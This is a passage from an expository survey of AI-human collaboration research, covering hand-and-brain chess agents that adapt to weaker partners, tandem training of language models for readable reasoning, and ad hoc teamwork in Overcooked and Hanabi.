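|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking | 0.54 (−0.03) | 1.38 (−0.27) | 0.25 (−0.01) |
| Helping, if the opposing junior replies first | 0.36 (0.26) | 0.61 (0.30) | 0.21 (0.34) |
| Helping, if the opposing senior replies first | 0.46 (0.15) | 1.88 (0.12) | 0.25 (0.20) |
| Indirect | 0.56 | −0.18 | 0.37 |

Unlike Leela, all three agents trick the opposing junior. EXP also helps its own junior far more than Leela does, and TREE helps somewhat. ATT shows no immediate helping effect, because its figures are positive but not clearly higher than Leela's, which are also positive, in either case. ATT's partner still loses less per move than Leela's partner does, because ATT tricks the opposing junior and steers the game over a longer stretch. A team's higher score is therefore weak evidence that the senior has made its partner's next move easier.

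EXP's help is three times as large when the opposing senior replies first. The researchers suggest that when the opposing junior replies, EXP tries more to trick it than to help its own partner. But EXP has to move before the coin decides who replies, so it can't choose between the two aims case by case. The same move must serve both, and its effect depends on who replies.

The indirect effects match how the agents work. EXP calculates only two moves and has no beneficial effect on the juniors beyond them. TREE searches further with Maia's network and ATT learned from whole games, and both have a lasting effect even when they did not make the move just before the junior's. The researchers' further analysis suggests that for these two agents the indirect effect matters more than the tricking.

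Hamade and colleagues also tested versions of EXP with only one of its two aims. The version that only tricked scored 62.5%, and the version that only helped scored 57.0%. Measured from an even score of 50%, tricking alone keeps 12.5 of the full agent's 16.5 points and helping alone keeps 7. (The two overlap, so they add up to more than the whole.)

The help-only result of 57% is more relevant than the headline 66.5% to most work that people share with an AI. When a web agent and its user fill in a form, there is no weak opponent to lure into a mistake, so the agent can improve the result only by making the user's part easier. The 66.5% figure therefore overstates the benefit to expect from such a task. Help alone can still be worthwhile, since 57% is what a lead of about 50 Elo points would produce.

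### When the senior only narrows the choice

Naming a piece type is a mild form of override because it may rule out the move the hand would have made. The researchers compared each move Maia made as the hand with the one it would have made if free to choose any piece.

If the brain names the type of piece that Maia was going to move anyway, the move doesn't change. If it names another type, Maia has to choose again. Finding the move the brain had in mind saves the team 4 to 6 points of win probability, but if Maia plays a different move with that type of piece, the team loses 1 to 2 points.

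EXP was the only brain that improved its hand's choices on average. Its hand, Maia, lost 3.33 points per move and would have lost 3.62 without instructions. TREE made its hand's choices worse, and its hand lost 3.55 points per move instead of 3.29, but TREE still had the best score in this game.

TREE succeeded for two reasons. First, its team faced positions that were easier for its hand. Playing alone, Maia would have lost 3.29 points per move in those positions, compared with 3.75 in the positions that Leela's team faced. Second, when TREE's choice of piece led its hand to play TREE's intended move, the opponents lost an average of 4.8 points on their next move, compared with 3.8 when Leela's choice led its hand to play Leela's intended move.

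TREE and ATT both agree with Maia more often than Leela does, so the researchers tested whether a team would do better without a brain. A team in which Maia played every move alone scored 40% against a team with Leela as the brain, so Leela's instructions do help, even though Maia often misreads them. Using a second Maia as the brain was worse than having no brain. That team scored the 27.5% shown in the earlier table, and the second Maia's instructions raised the hand's loss from 3.60 to 4.25 points per move. Restricting a partner's choices helps only if the partner restricting them judges the position better.

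### When the junior is a different player

All these results come from seniors that had an exact model of their junior. The researchers then changed the junior's skill, identity and style.

To test the effect of the junior's skill, the researchers built a second set of agents around Maia 1900, the strongest Maia. With Maia 1900 as the junior, these agents also beat Leela's team, except that TREE gained nothing in the tag team. When they swapped the juniors, some of the agents built for Maia 1100 failed with Maia 1900, but none of those built for Maia 1900 failed with Maia 1100.

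Their explanation is that agents built for the weaker junior take more risks to exploit it. The trap in the earlier example shows how this could happen. Suppose the opposing junior now replies as well as Leela does, and nothing else changes. The solid move is then worth 55 on average and the trap 52, so an agent that still expects the old mistake loses 3 points by setting the trap.

The opposite error is to expect good replies and play the solid move against a junior that would have fallen for the trap. The agent gets 58 instead of 65, but Leela would also have got 58, so the agent does not fall behind. Training never penalizes a missed trap the way it penalizes a failed one. Hamade and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. If it is right, the advantage of building for a stronger junior comes largely from expecting better replies from opponents, and it may not hold in a task without them.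 In such a task, an AI that expects too much of its partner can leave them positions they cannot handle.

For identity, the researchers used models of particular people. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) had made such models in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* by training Maia further on one person's games, which raised its accuracy in predicting that person's moves by more than 4 percentage points. The models capture a player's style well enough that, given 100 games by one player, they could identify that player from 400 candidates 98% of the time.

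Hamade and colleagues tested EXP with juniors modeled on 23 Lichess players rated between 1400 and 1900. EXP did not have these models, so it predicted each junior's moves with the ordinary Maia closest to that player's rating. Its median win share was 53.3%. After 3,000 games per player, it was ahead by a statistically significant margin with 18 of the 23, and the results for the other five were not statistically significant.

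So a rough idea of the partner's level is enough for a small advantage. The fall from 66.5% to 53.3% probably overstates how much the rougher model reduces that advantage, because all 23 players are rated well above Maia 1100, and better juniors make fewer mistakes for a senior to prevent or provoke. In an earlier trial with models of two players, rated 1650 and 1950, seniors built for Maia 1900 generally still won, but by smaller margins than seniors playing with the junior they were built for.

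The agents failed when the junior's style changed. One test used a version of Stockfish that searches only a few moves deep, adjusted to be about as strong as Maia 1100. Agents built for Maia lost when this engine was their junior, and agents built for the shallow Stockfish lost when Maia was their junior. EXP could work with the shallow Stockfish if it had a model of that engine, but ATT could not learn to work with it even after training with it.

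A partner's rating reflects how often they make mistakes, but not in which positions. EXP's trap works only if the junior misses that threat, and a quiet move helps only if this partner finds the follow-up easy. But the failure is less discouraging for work with people than it first appears, because McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that a shallow Stockfish does not play like a weak human. A club player is likely to have more in common with Maia than with a cut-down search engine, though how much more has to be tested with club players.

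### From models of people to people

Every junior in these experiments was a program. Hamade and colleagues name tests with human players as the natural next step, but no such test of TREE, EXP or ATT was known by December 2026. Maia Chess (2024) opened a public website where people can play hand and brain with Maia as their partner, but its announcement gives no results. Maia is also the junior from the original experiments, not one of the seniors built to adapt.

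The closest experiment with people is in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, where 21 chess club members played hand and brain with Maia 1500. The members' ratings ran from 400 to 2200, so Maia was the stronger partner for some and the weaker one for others. Each member and Maia played one full game against a program rated about the same as the member. The pairs won 13 games, drew 4 and lost 4.

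That record does not show whether Maia helped, because nobody played the same opponents alone. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (2026) argues that a study should compare the human alone, the AI alone and the team wherever it can. A test of EXP with human juniors would be most useful if it repeated the comparison that Hamade and colleagues made with Maia, pairing the same people once with EXP as their senior and once with Leela.

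The interviews with the 21 players point to a problem that could not appear with Maia as the weaker partner, because Maia forms no opinion of its teammate. When the players' own partner, Maia, made moves they could not explain, some stopped trusting it and began to restrict what it could do. One became convinced that it was playing badly on purpose, though it was only making the mistakes of a 1500-rated player. EXP and TREE deliberately choose moves that a strong engine rates as inferior. A human partner who notices this may conclude that the senior is incompetent and may then spend their turns undoing its work.

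People also carry plans from one move to the next. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) note that a player's earlier choices can help predict the next one, even though the current position contains everything that matters under the rules of chess. In a tag team, the senior's move may disrupt a plan the human has been following for several turns. EXP's calculation is based on who might move next and what they usually play in such a position, so it would not account for the plan unless its model of the human used earlier moves.

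Models of human players have improved since the original experiments. The newest version, Maia-3, correctly predicts 57.1% of human moves in the test that Monroe and colleagues used, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia model closest to each player's rating. It uses the preceding positions as well as the current one. The remaining errors matter less for an agent like EXP because it averages over the moves a partner might make instead of relying on one exact guess. But EXP still needs accurate probabilities, and *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises the usual accuracy score for failing to capture how much people's choices vary.

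Fitting a model to one player also takes far fewer games now. According to *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), the earlier method needed about 5,000 of a player's games to predict their moves better than ordinary Maia, and it did worse than ordinary Maia with only 1,000. A newer method, Maia4All, learns from prototype players with around 2,500 games each, then matches a new player to the prototypes and adjusts the result. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* reports that as few as 20 of the new player's games can be enough for this. A club player's online games could supply those before the partnership begins, but they would show how the player handles positions they created themselves, which would be quite different from the ones a senior would leave them.

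## Training language models by random handoffs

A language model's half-written answer is also a state from which a partner can continue. Suppose a model must prove that the whole numbers from 1 to $n$ add up to $n(n+1)/2$. It could start with a generating function, which packs a whole sequence of numbers into one algebraic expression, or it could check the formula for $n=1$, as a school textbook would. Both openings lead to a correct proof, but a weaker partner who takes over after the first line can probably finish only the second.

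Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model no incentive to prefer the textbook opening. The model writes many answers, a program checks the final results, and training makes the successful answers more likely, however obscure they are. *Tandem Training for Language Models*, the source of the proof example, addresses this with the coin flip from tag-team chess. The paper counts a solution as intelligible to a weaker model if that model can take over at random points without making the solution fail, a property it calls handoff robustness.

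### Two models write one answer

Tandem training repeats the following steps.

1. A senior model, which training will change, and a frozen junior model, which stays the same throughout, receive the same problem.
2. Both propose the next token (a word or part of a word), based on the problem and everything written so far. The answer gets the token from whichever model currently has the turn.
3. Whenever the next token would begin a new word, a fair coin decides which model has the turn from there.
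4. A program checks the final result and gives one reward for the whole answer.
5. An update makes the senior more likely to write as it did in the successful answers.

After training, the senior can work alone. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* expresses the senior's goal as a loss, a quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim M_p}\Big[\sum_{t:\,a_t=\mathrm{sen}} A_t\,\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid h_t)\Big]$$

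Here $\theta$ stands for the senior's adjustable parameters and $\pi_\theta$ for its policy. A complete answer is $y$, its token at position $t$ is $y_t$, and $h_t$ is the problem plus the tokens before $y_t$. The answers that the two models write together have distribution $M_p$, where $p$ is the coin's bias (0.5 in the experiments), and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those answers. The label $a_t$ shows which model wrote token $t$, so that the sum includes only the senior's tokens.

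The advantage, $A_t$, measures how well the whole answer did compared with other answers to the same problem. The pair writes eight answers to each problem, and each answer scores 1 if correct and 0 if not. The advantage is the answer's score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then raises the probability of everything the senior wrote in the correct answers and lowers the probability of what it wrote in the wrong ones.

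The sum excludes the junior's tokens, but they still affect the senior through the reward. If the senior takes a valid shortcut and the junior misreads it, the answer fails and the senior becomes less likely to take that shortcut. The senior may also lose credit for a clear step because the junior made an unrelated mistake, so the method needs many answers to average out these effects.

### Holding on to a turn by never ending it

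People usually hand over whole sentences or steps, but the 2026 method flips a coin at every word so that a model can't prolong its own turn. If the flip came only at the end of a sentence, the model holding the turn would control when it happened. The team tends to score higher when the stronger model, the senior, writes more, so training could reward the senior for never ending its sentence. It could join a whole solution together with commas, which would leave the junior nothing to write and give the senior no reason to be clear.

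With a flip at every word, the senior has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of keeping the turn through ten flips. Mathematical notation partly reopens the loophole because the method recognises a new word by the space before it, and a long formula may contain no spaces. The 2026 version therefore also flips the coin after 32 tokens without a new word. The same loophole can appear wherever one partner must hand over at the end of a step but also decides when the step ends.

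However, word-level turns are a weak test of understanding, because a junior that adds "the" or "equals" in the right place has not shown that it could carry out the next step.

### Grade-school problems with Llama-2

*Tandem Training for Language Models* used GSM8K, a collection of 8,792 grade-school word problems. The senior was a version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model specially trained on these problems, and it solved 39% of the test questions. The junior was the general chat version, which solved 24%.

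The senior had also learned a notation that the junior did not use. After an expression such as "14 / 2 =", it repeated the calculation as "«14/2=7»" before giving the result. The brackets appeared in 99% of its answers before tandem training and in none after 20 updates. When the researchers trained the senior in the same way on answers it wrote alone, the figure stayed at 99%, so reinforcement learning by itself did not cause the drop.

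The control doesn't rule out imitation as an explanation. In the main experiments, training made every word of a successful answer more likely, including the junior's words. The senior may therefore have dropped the brackets partly because it was learning to imitate the junior, whether or not the brackets confused the junior. In a follow-up experiment, the junior's words counted only a fifth as much as the senior's and the brackets still disappeared, which makes imitation a less likely explanation but doesn't exclude it. The loss in the 2026 paper removes this direct imitation by giving the junior's words no weight.

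The senior's accuracy fell to 33% after 20 updates and later settled at around 30%. Accuracy also fell from 40% to 34% when the senior trained alone, so the handoffs were probably not the main cause. The researchers suspect that the senior learned mostly from easy problems because their simple training method discarded failed answers. In the follow-up, failed answers counted against the senior, and its accuracy stayed at about 40%.

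The senior also adopted its partner's language. When the junior worked in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian, the English-speaking senior switched completely to that language within 80 updates for Bulgarian and 50 for the others. In another test, two general models started in different languages, and the senior always wrote in English for a while, even when neither had started in it. Early answers mixed the two languages, which seemed to disrupt both models until they fell back on English. The frozen junior kept returning to its own language, and the senior eventually switched to it.

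This was not always the best outcome for the team. The general model solved 24% of the problems in English but only 12% in Serbian, so both partners might have done better in English. The senior did all the adapting because the junior could not learn, whereas a human partner might have agreed to switch to English.

### Competition problems with Qwen3

*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* applied the method to harder problems and a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has 4 billion parameters. The senior trained on about 40,000 competition problems. The junior was a frozen copy of the same model from before this training, so the two differed only in what the senior had learned since.

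In the main test, the two models alternated at every blank line, which roughly marks the end of a reasoning step. Handoff robustness is the team's score divided by the senior's solo score, both measured as pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts is correct. The tandem-trained senior kept 99.8% of its solo score, while a senior with ordinary training kept 94.3%.

A high ratio alone does not show that a senior is good, because a senior that had learned nothing would still be identical to the junior, and handoffs between them would not lower the score on average. Judging a senior therefore also requires the solo and team scores, which the next table gives for eight attempts per problem, averaged over three test sets. The table includes a third senior that training pulled directly toward the junior.

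| Training of the senior | Senior alone | With the junior | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.0% | 52.7% | 94% |
| Ordinary, with a pull toward the junior | 56.0% | 52.9% | 94% |
| Tandem | 55.2% | 55.8% | 101% |

The tandem-trained senior performs about as well alone as the others and better with a partner, but the benefit is modest. With one attempt per problem, its team's solve rate was about 1.4 percentage points higher than that of the team with the ordinary senior, a difference unlikely to be chance ($p=0.005$). When a coin flip at each blank line replaced strict alternation, the tandem team still led on all four test sets, but its average lead at eight attempts fell from 3.1 points to 1.6.

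The third senior is trained with a simpler method, which penalizes it for writing differently from the junior. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the senior's next-token probabilities are from the junior's. The reward still comes only from answers the senior wrote alone. Tandem training lets the senior differ wherever the junior can cope, but this penalty does not depend on whether a difference matters to the partner, so an unusual synonym and a baffling leap in the argument can incur the same penalty. A stronger penalty made the senior's reasoning easier for the junior to predict, but it lowered both the solo and the team scores.

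After enough training, the tandem senior's performance fell sharply, so the researchers kept the version that had done best with its partner. Each step took about twice as long as in ordinary training because two models had to run. Reaching the best version took 9.4 hours, compared with 7.8 for ordinary training.

### Does continuing an answer require understanding it?

The 2026 researchers acknowledge that a team may succeed because one member corrects the other's errors or because the two divide the work. If the junior writes that 7 × 8 is 54 and the senior corrects it on the next turn, the team can reach the right answer even if the junior understood nothing. The senior might also do all the difficult steps while the junior restates results and does routine arithmetic. In both cases, the team's score overstates how well the junior followed the reasoning.

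Some of the evidence avoids this problem because it comes from answers that the senior wrote alone. The researchers measured how well the junior predicted each token of those answers. The junior gave the senior's actual next token a geometric-average probability of about 87.6% after ordinary training and about 88.5% after tandem training. Most of the improvement came at the start of steps that depend on earlier text, such as "So L=3 works", where the reader must remember what L is. The junior predicted the start of self-contained steps about equally well after both kinds of training.

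So tandem training changes both how the senior writes and how it handles a partner's mistakes. But a reader can predict the next word of an argument without being able to judge whether the argument is right.

Coping with bad reasoning and using good reasoning are also separate skills. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested both in open models with up to 32 billion parameters. First, they interrupted a model's correct reasoning with a passage about a different problem. The model with the best average score on mathematics, 82.6%, recovered only 33.4% of the time, while a much smaller model that averaged 59.9% recovered 98.4% of the time. Then they gave ten of the weaker models the beginning of a stronger model's correct reasoning on problems they could almost never solve alone. On the mathematics problems hard for all ten, no model solved more than 9.2%. When problems are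 that far beyond the junior, a tandem's success probably depends mostly on the senior's own turns.

A better test of intelligibility would have the junior finish the answer without handing back control. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) used this test on partial reasoning from 12 models, none of them trained in tandem. The most accurate model ranked 11th for how much its reasoning helped weaker models reach the answer. Overall, more accurate models tended to help slightly less (correlation of −0.39), though the model that helped most, Kimi K2 Thinking, was also among the most accurate.

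Partial reasoning can also help by giving away the answer, so Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only passages that came before the answer first appeared. The ranking changed little. The same test on a tandem-trained senior would measure how much of its advantage remains when it cannot correct the junior afterwards.

### Larger models and human readers

The juniors in both tandem papers are small models. In the nearest test at a larger scale, the trained model is the weaker partner rather than the stronger one. In *Allspark*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to alternate stretches of reasoning with a frozen copy of itself, then replaced the copy with a stronger model that always wrote the final answer.

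In the smaller experiment, the stronger model solved 96.9% of 128 mathematics questions alone, 93.0% with an untrained partner, 89.8% with a partner trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, and 96.1% with a partner trained by alternation. Ordinary training made the small model a worse partner, as it did in the Qwen3 experiment. Training by alternation removed most of the loss from adding a partner, but the team still did no better than the stronger model alone, at least in mathematics.

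The gains were larger on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Adding a trained partner raised the score of Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters, by 11.5 percentage points. But the baseline was Kimi working alone, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the training from the effect of having any partner. The procedure for the pair also stopped the reasoning and requested an answer if it ran too long, whereas Kimi alone had to answer unprompted.

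Handoff robustness also covers only teamwork where the partners share all the relevant information. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave each of two models half of a maze map and required them to agree on every move. Most of the 32 models did worse with an identical copy of themselves than alone. In one failed conversation, one model gave positions as row and column while the other read them as column and row. A person who takes over from an AI often knows things that are not in the shared text, so a senior that writes clearly may still have to ask questions.

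If people only need to check an answer, the model can make it readable after solving the problem. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions so that a weaker model could check them. The rewritten solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, nearly matching the solver's 57.0%, while a single model trained to do both reached 22.3%. But rewriting a finished solution does not help a partner who has to take over halfway through, and Kim and Lee did not test their method with people.

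A small model may be a poor stand-in for a human reader. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four models on several styles of reasoning and asked 100 people to rate the same styles. Three of the four models were most accurate when trained on raw reasoning from DeepSeek R1, but people found that style the hardest to follow. The experiment tested learning from reasoning, not continuing it, but it shows that reasoning that helps a model can still be difficult for people to read.

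People may still benefit from some of the same changes. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) reports a user study in which people found reasoning more useful and easier to use when an interactive display divided it into self-contained steps. Tandem training makes steps slightly more self-contained. In the Qwen3 senior, 33.5% of steps depended on earlier text, compared with 35.5% after ordinary training.

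The 2026 tandem researchers would like to train with juniors that imitate people at particular skill levels. They consider this impractical for now because no general-purpose language model imitates human skill levels as accurately as Maia does in chess. Until one does, researchers could run a direct test by giving people half-finished solutions from both kinds of senior and comparing how many they can complete.

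## Working with a partner the AI has never met

The seniors in tag-team chess had models of their junior, and the tandem-trained senior practised with its junior before testing. A web agent usually has neither advantage when a new user takes over a form the agent has partly filled in, so it has to learn how the user acts while they work together.

### Ad hoc teamwork

Ad hoc teamwork means cooperating with partners without any earlier coordination. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) introduce it in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* with the example of strangers who rush to help an injured cyclist in a park. They may not know who has a phone, who can give first aid, or who speaks the same language. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) lists the usual assumptions: the agent has no prior agreement with its teammates, it cannot control them, and they are trying to cooperate.

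Stone and colleagues also proposed a procedure for comparing two agents as ad hoc teammates.

1. Draw a task at random. From a pool of possible teammates, draw a team that can do such tasks to a minimum standard.
2. Remove one member of the team at random.
3. Put the first agent in the empty place and record the team's score, then do the same with the second agent.
4. Repeat many times. The agent with the higher total is the better teammate for that pool.

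The procedure scores the whole team, so an agent gets no credit for brilliant moves that its partners cannot follow up. The result also depends on the pool of partners. Suppose one agent scores 70 with cautious partners and 40 with bold ones, while another scores 55 with both. If two-thirds of the pool are cautious, the first agent wins with an average of 60. If two-thirds are bold, it averages 50 and loses. Most experiments fill the pool with other programs because tests with people are slow and expensive. An agent that ranks high among programs may rank much lower among people.

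### Inferring the partner's type

An AI can work with an unfamiliar partner by keeping a list of policies the partner might be following, called types, and assigning each a probability. After each of the partner's moves, the AI raises the probability of the types that predicted the move well. It then chooses its best response given the updated probabilities.

A family of algorithms called PLASTIC works this way, with types that can come from experts or from the behaviour of past teammates. In small tasks, the program plans ahead using the moves each type would make. *Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Complex Domains* (Barrett and Stone, 2015) applied the idea to simulated robot soccer, which has too many situations for such planning. This version learns a policy in advance for playing with each past team, then reuses whichever policy suits the current team.

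The update follows Bayes' rule. If $h_k(a \mid s)$ is the probability that type $k$ plays action $a$ in state $s$, then after seeing $a$ the AI's probability for type $k$ becomes

$$P(k \mid a, s) = \frac{P(k)\,h_k(a \mid s)}{\sum_j P(j)\,h_j(a \mid s)}$$

In the earlier choice between the sharp move A and the quiet move B, the human finds the right reply in sharp positions either 40% or 80% of the time, and the AI should play A only if it is at least 79% sure that it has the 80% player. If the AI starts out 50% sure of this and the human finds the right reply in a sharp position, the probability rises to $0.5 \times 0.8 / (0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4) = 0.67$. Further replies change it as follows.

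| What the AI has seen | Probability of the 80% player | Better move |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | B |
| One right reply | 0.67 | B |
| Two right replies | 0.80 | A |
| Two right replies, then a miss | 0.57 | B |

The miss has a large effect because the 40% player misses three times as often as the 80% player. Replies in quiet positions have no effect because both types find the right reply 80% of the time.

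### When the partner fits none of the types

Bayes' rule assigns all the probability to the types on the list, even if none of them fits the human well. Suppose the human finds 65% of the right replies in sharp positions. After seeing 65 right replies in 100, the AI is more than 99% sure that its partner is the 80% player. It therefore plays A, which it values at 0.78, but with this human A is worth 0.69 and B is worth 0.73. More replies at the same rate would make the AI more confident in this mistake, and it would keep choosing A.

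The AI can detect this problem by checking whether the type it considers most likely predicts the human's replies well, not just better than the other types do. An 80% player would find 65 or fewer of 100 replies less than once in 1,000 runs, so the AI has good reason to think that its list is incomplete. Adding a 60% type would correct the AI's choice here, because that type fits the human best and B is the best choice with such a partner. In chess, the AI could also add the models of individual players described earlier.

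A single surprising move can also eliminate a good type. If a type gives the observed move a probability of 0, Bayes' rule reduces that type's probability to 0 permanently. PLASTIC can instead multiply each type's probability by

$$1 - \eta\,\big(1 - h_k(a \mid s)\big)$$

and then rescale the results to add up to 1. The constant $\eta$ is at most 0.5, so no type loses more than half its weight in one step before the rescaling.

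For example, suppose one type gives nine of the partner's ten moves a probability of 1 and the tenth a probability of 0, while another type gives each move a probability of 0.25. If both types start out equally likely, Bayes' rule assigns all the probability to the second type, although its predictions were poor. With $\eta = 0.5$, the gentler rule assigns 98% to the first type.

With the gentler rule, the AI learns more slowly. In the chess example, one right reply raises the probability that the human is the 80% player to 0.56 instead of 0.67. The AI would also still come to treat a human who finds the right reply 65% of the time as an 80% player.

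### Unfamiliar states in Overcooked

Another approach is to train one agent that can cope with many partners from the start. Self-play is not enough, because the agent only meets partners that behave as it does. One remedy is the human model that Carroll and colleagues used in Overcooked. Strouse and colleagues proposed another in 2021, called fictitious co-play, which needs no human data. It trains a group of agents by self-play, saves copies of each at several stages, and then trains a final agent to play well with all the copies. The early copies play badly, so the final agent also gets practice with weak partners. Both cooks in Overcooked act at once, so the game has tested these remedies for partner modelling but not for turn-taking.

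In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) investigated why self-play fails in this game. They trained ten agents separately by self-play in each of five kitchens, then compared how each agent scored when paired with a copy of itself and when paired with the other nine, which is called cross-play. They then trained another ten agents per kitchen, also by self-play, but started the practice episodes from situations that had arisen when different agents played together. No two of these new agents trained together, so they could not develop shared habits.

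| Kitchen | Ordinary training, with a copy | Ordinary training, with a stranger | Varied starts, with a copy | Varied starts, with a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In the three kitchens where agents did badly with unfamiliar partners, training them from varied starting states recovered much or nearly all of the lost performance. Most of the failures therefore came from states the agents had never practised in, rather than from incompatible plans. The researchers saw the same weakness when they played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had released. If the human left plates on several counters, an agent might stand in a corner or keep picking up and putting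 down the same onion, although it could do every step of making soup.

This matters for alternating control because an AI that takes over from a person starts from states it would never have produced itself. A simple precaution is to start some training episodes from states that people leave behind. The result also suggests that, in the earlier Overcooked experiment, the agent trained with a human model may have done better partly because it had practised in messier kitchens, not only because it had learned how people play.

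Gessler and colleagues then built a harder version of the game, OvercookedV2, in which sometimes only one cook can see the recipe. In one layout, that cook can press a button that shows the recipe to both, but pressing it loses points. Agents trained by self-play avoid this penalty by inventing a code, such as putting an ingredient on a particular counter. They average 154 points with copies of themselves and −55 with strangers, who misread the code and deliver the wrong dish. Training with varied starts raises the score with strangers only to −17. Agents trained by fictitious co-play score highest with strangers, at 46, but only 64 with copies of themselves.

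No method closed the gap in any of the six new layouts. Two of them have no button, and in those two no fixed policy can work with a stranger. The partners have to agree on a code during the game, using only the feedback they get when a dish is right.

### Hints and conventions in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game with strict turns and no discussion. In the two-player version, each player holds five cards and can see the partner's cards but not their own. The 50-card deck has five colours, each with three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team builds a pile in each colour from 1 up to 5 and scores a point per card, so the maximum is 25.

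On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint. A hint identifies all the partner's cards of one colour or one number and uses one of eight tokens, which the team can regain by discarding. The team loses a life when a player plays a card that does not fit on a pile. The third such mistake ends the game, and under strict scoring the team then gets 0.

A partner can learn much more from a hint than its literal content. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) gives an example in which a player knows from earlier hints that one of their cards is red or blue and is not a 1. The red pile has reached 1 and the blue pile has reached 3. Eight unseen cards fit the description, and three of them (one red 2 and two blue 4s) could go on a pile. Based on the literal information alone, playing the card would fail with probability $5/8$.

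Now suppose the partner points to the card as red. It could be the red 2, 3, 4 or 5, with one copy of each still unseen, and only the 2 fits. Taken literally, the hint raises the probability of failure to $3/4$. But if both players usually point only to cards that can be played immediately, the card must be the red 2 and playing it is safe. If the partner instead meant "keep this card", perhaps because it is the only red 5, a player who follows that convention wastes it by playing it.

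A convention is an arbitrary habit, since a different one would have worked as well. Two strangers with different conventions can each play sensibly and still fail together. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) paired learning agents from separate training runs, and the pairs scored only slightly more than zero.

### Training agents without private codes

Hu and colleagues introduced a method called other-play in 2020 to stop agents from relying on arbitrary labels. In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable. A pair that trains together could agree that a red hint means "play your newest card", while another pair uses blue for the same message. Other-play trains an agent with a copy of itself whose colours have been shuffled at random, and looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

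$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[\,J(\pi, \phi(\pi))\,\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is a random relabelling and $J$ is the pair's expected score. If a code depends on one particular colour, the relabelled partner uses that colour only one time in five, so training discourages the code. A habit of pointing out 1s at the start of the game survives, because exchanging 1s for 4s would change the game.

Other-play requires the designer to list the interchangeable labels in advance, and it does not remove every private code. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) note in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* that some agents trained with other-play still use colour hints to tell the partner to discard the fifth card. The method also assumes that the partner learned to play with strangers in a similar way, but human players often agree on conventions before a game and discuss the game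 afterwards.

Off-belief learning (Hu and colleagues, 2021) instead controls how the agent interprets its partner's past moves. At level 1, the agent treats those moves as if they were random, so it takes a hint to mean little more than what it literally states. At level 2, it treats them as the moves of a level-1 player, which lets it infer somewhat more, and so on. Each level builds on the one below, so separately trained agents tend to reach the same interpretations. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports games between programs in which level-4 agents averaged 24.2 with a copy of themselves and 23.9 with a separately trained agent of the same kind.

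### Playing with models of people

Programs that agree with each other may still be hard for people to understand. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built test partners from 101,096 two-player games on the website hanab.live. They trained programs to imitate the players, then improved them by self-play with a penalty for drifting from human choices. Each competing agent plays 1,000 games with these partners. Competitors may train on only 1,858 of the human two-player games and cannot download the test partners, which makes it hard to tailor an agent to them.

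| Agent | Average score in two-player games |
|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.0 |
| Best response to a model of human players | 19.4 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.0 |
| Other-play | 13.9 |
| Self-play | 10.2 |
| Imitation of human players | 2.1 |

Off-belief learning ranked first without using any human games. Imitation ranked last because an imitator hasn't learned how to act in situations missing from its examples, and in Hanabi three mistakes can reduce a good score to 0. Other-play's median score was 19, well above its average of 13.9, so it probably did well in most games and failed badly in some.

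More human data also helped. When the researchers gave the best-response method all the human games instead of 1,858, its average score rose from 19.4 to 22.6, almost equal to the 22.8 that the test partners score with copies of themselves. That agent had an unusual advantage because its model of people and the test partners came from the same games. A company with many records of its users might have a similar advantage, but an agent meeting a new community would not.

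Dizdarević and colleagues also tested the language model DeepSeek-R1 without any Hanabi training. It averaged 5.4 points in 100 two-player games, and 9.9 when the prompt described the players' conventions. R1 dates from early 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to current models. Still, the increase shows how much an agent can gain from being told its partner's habits.

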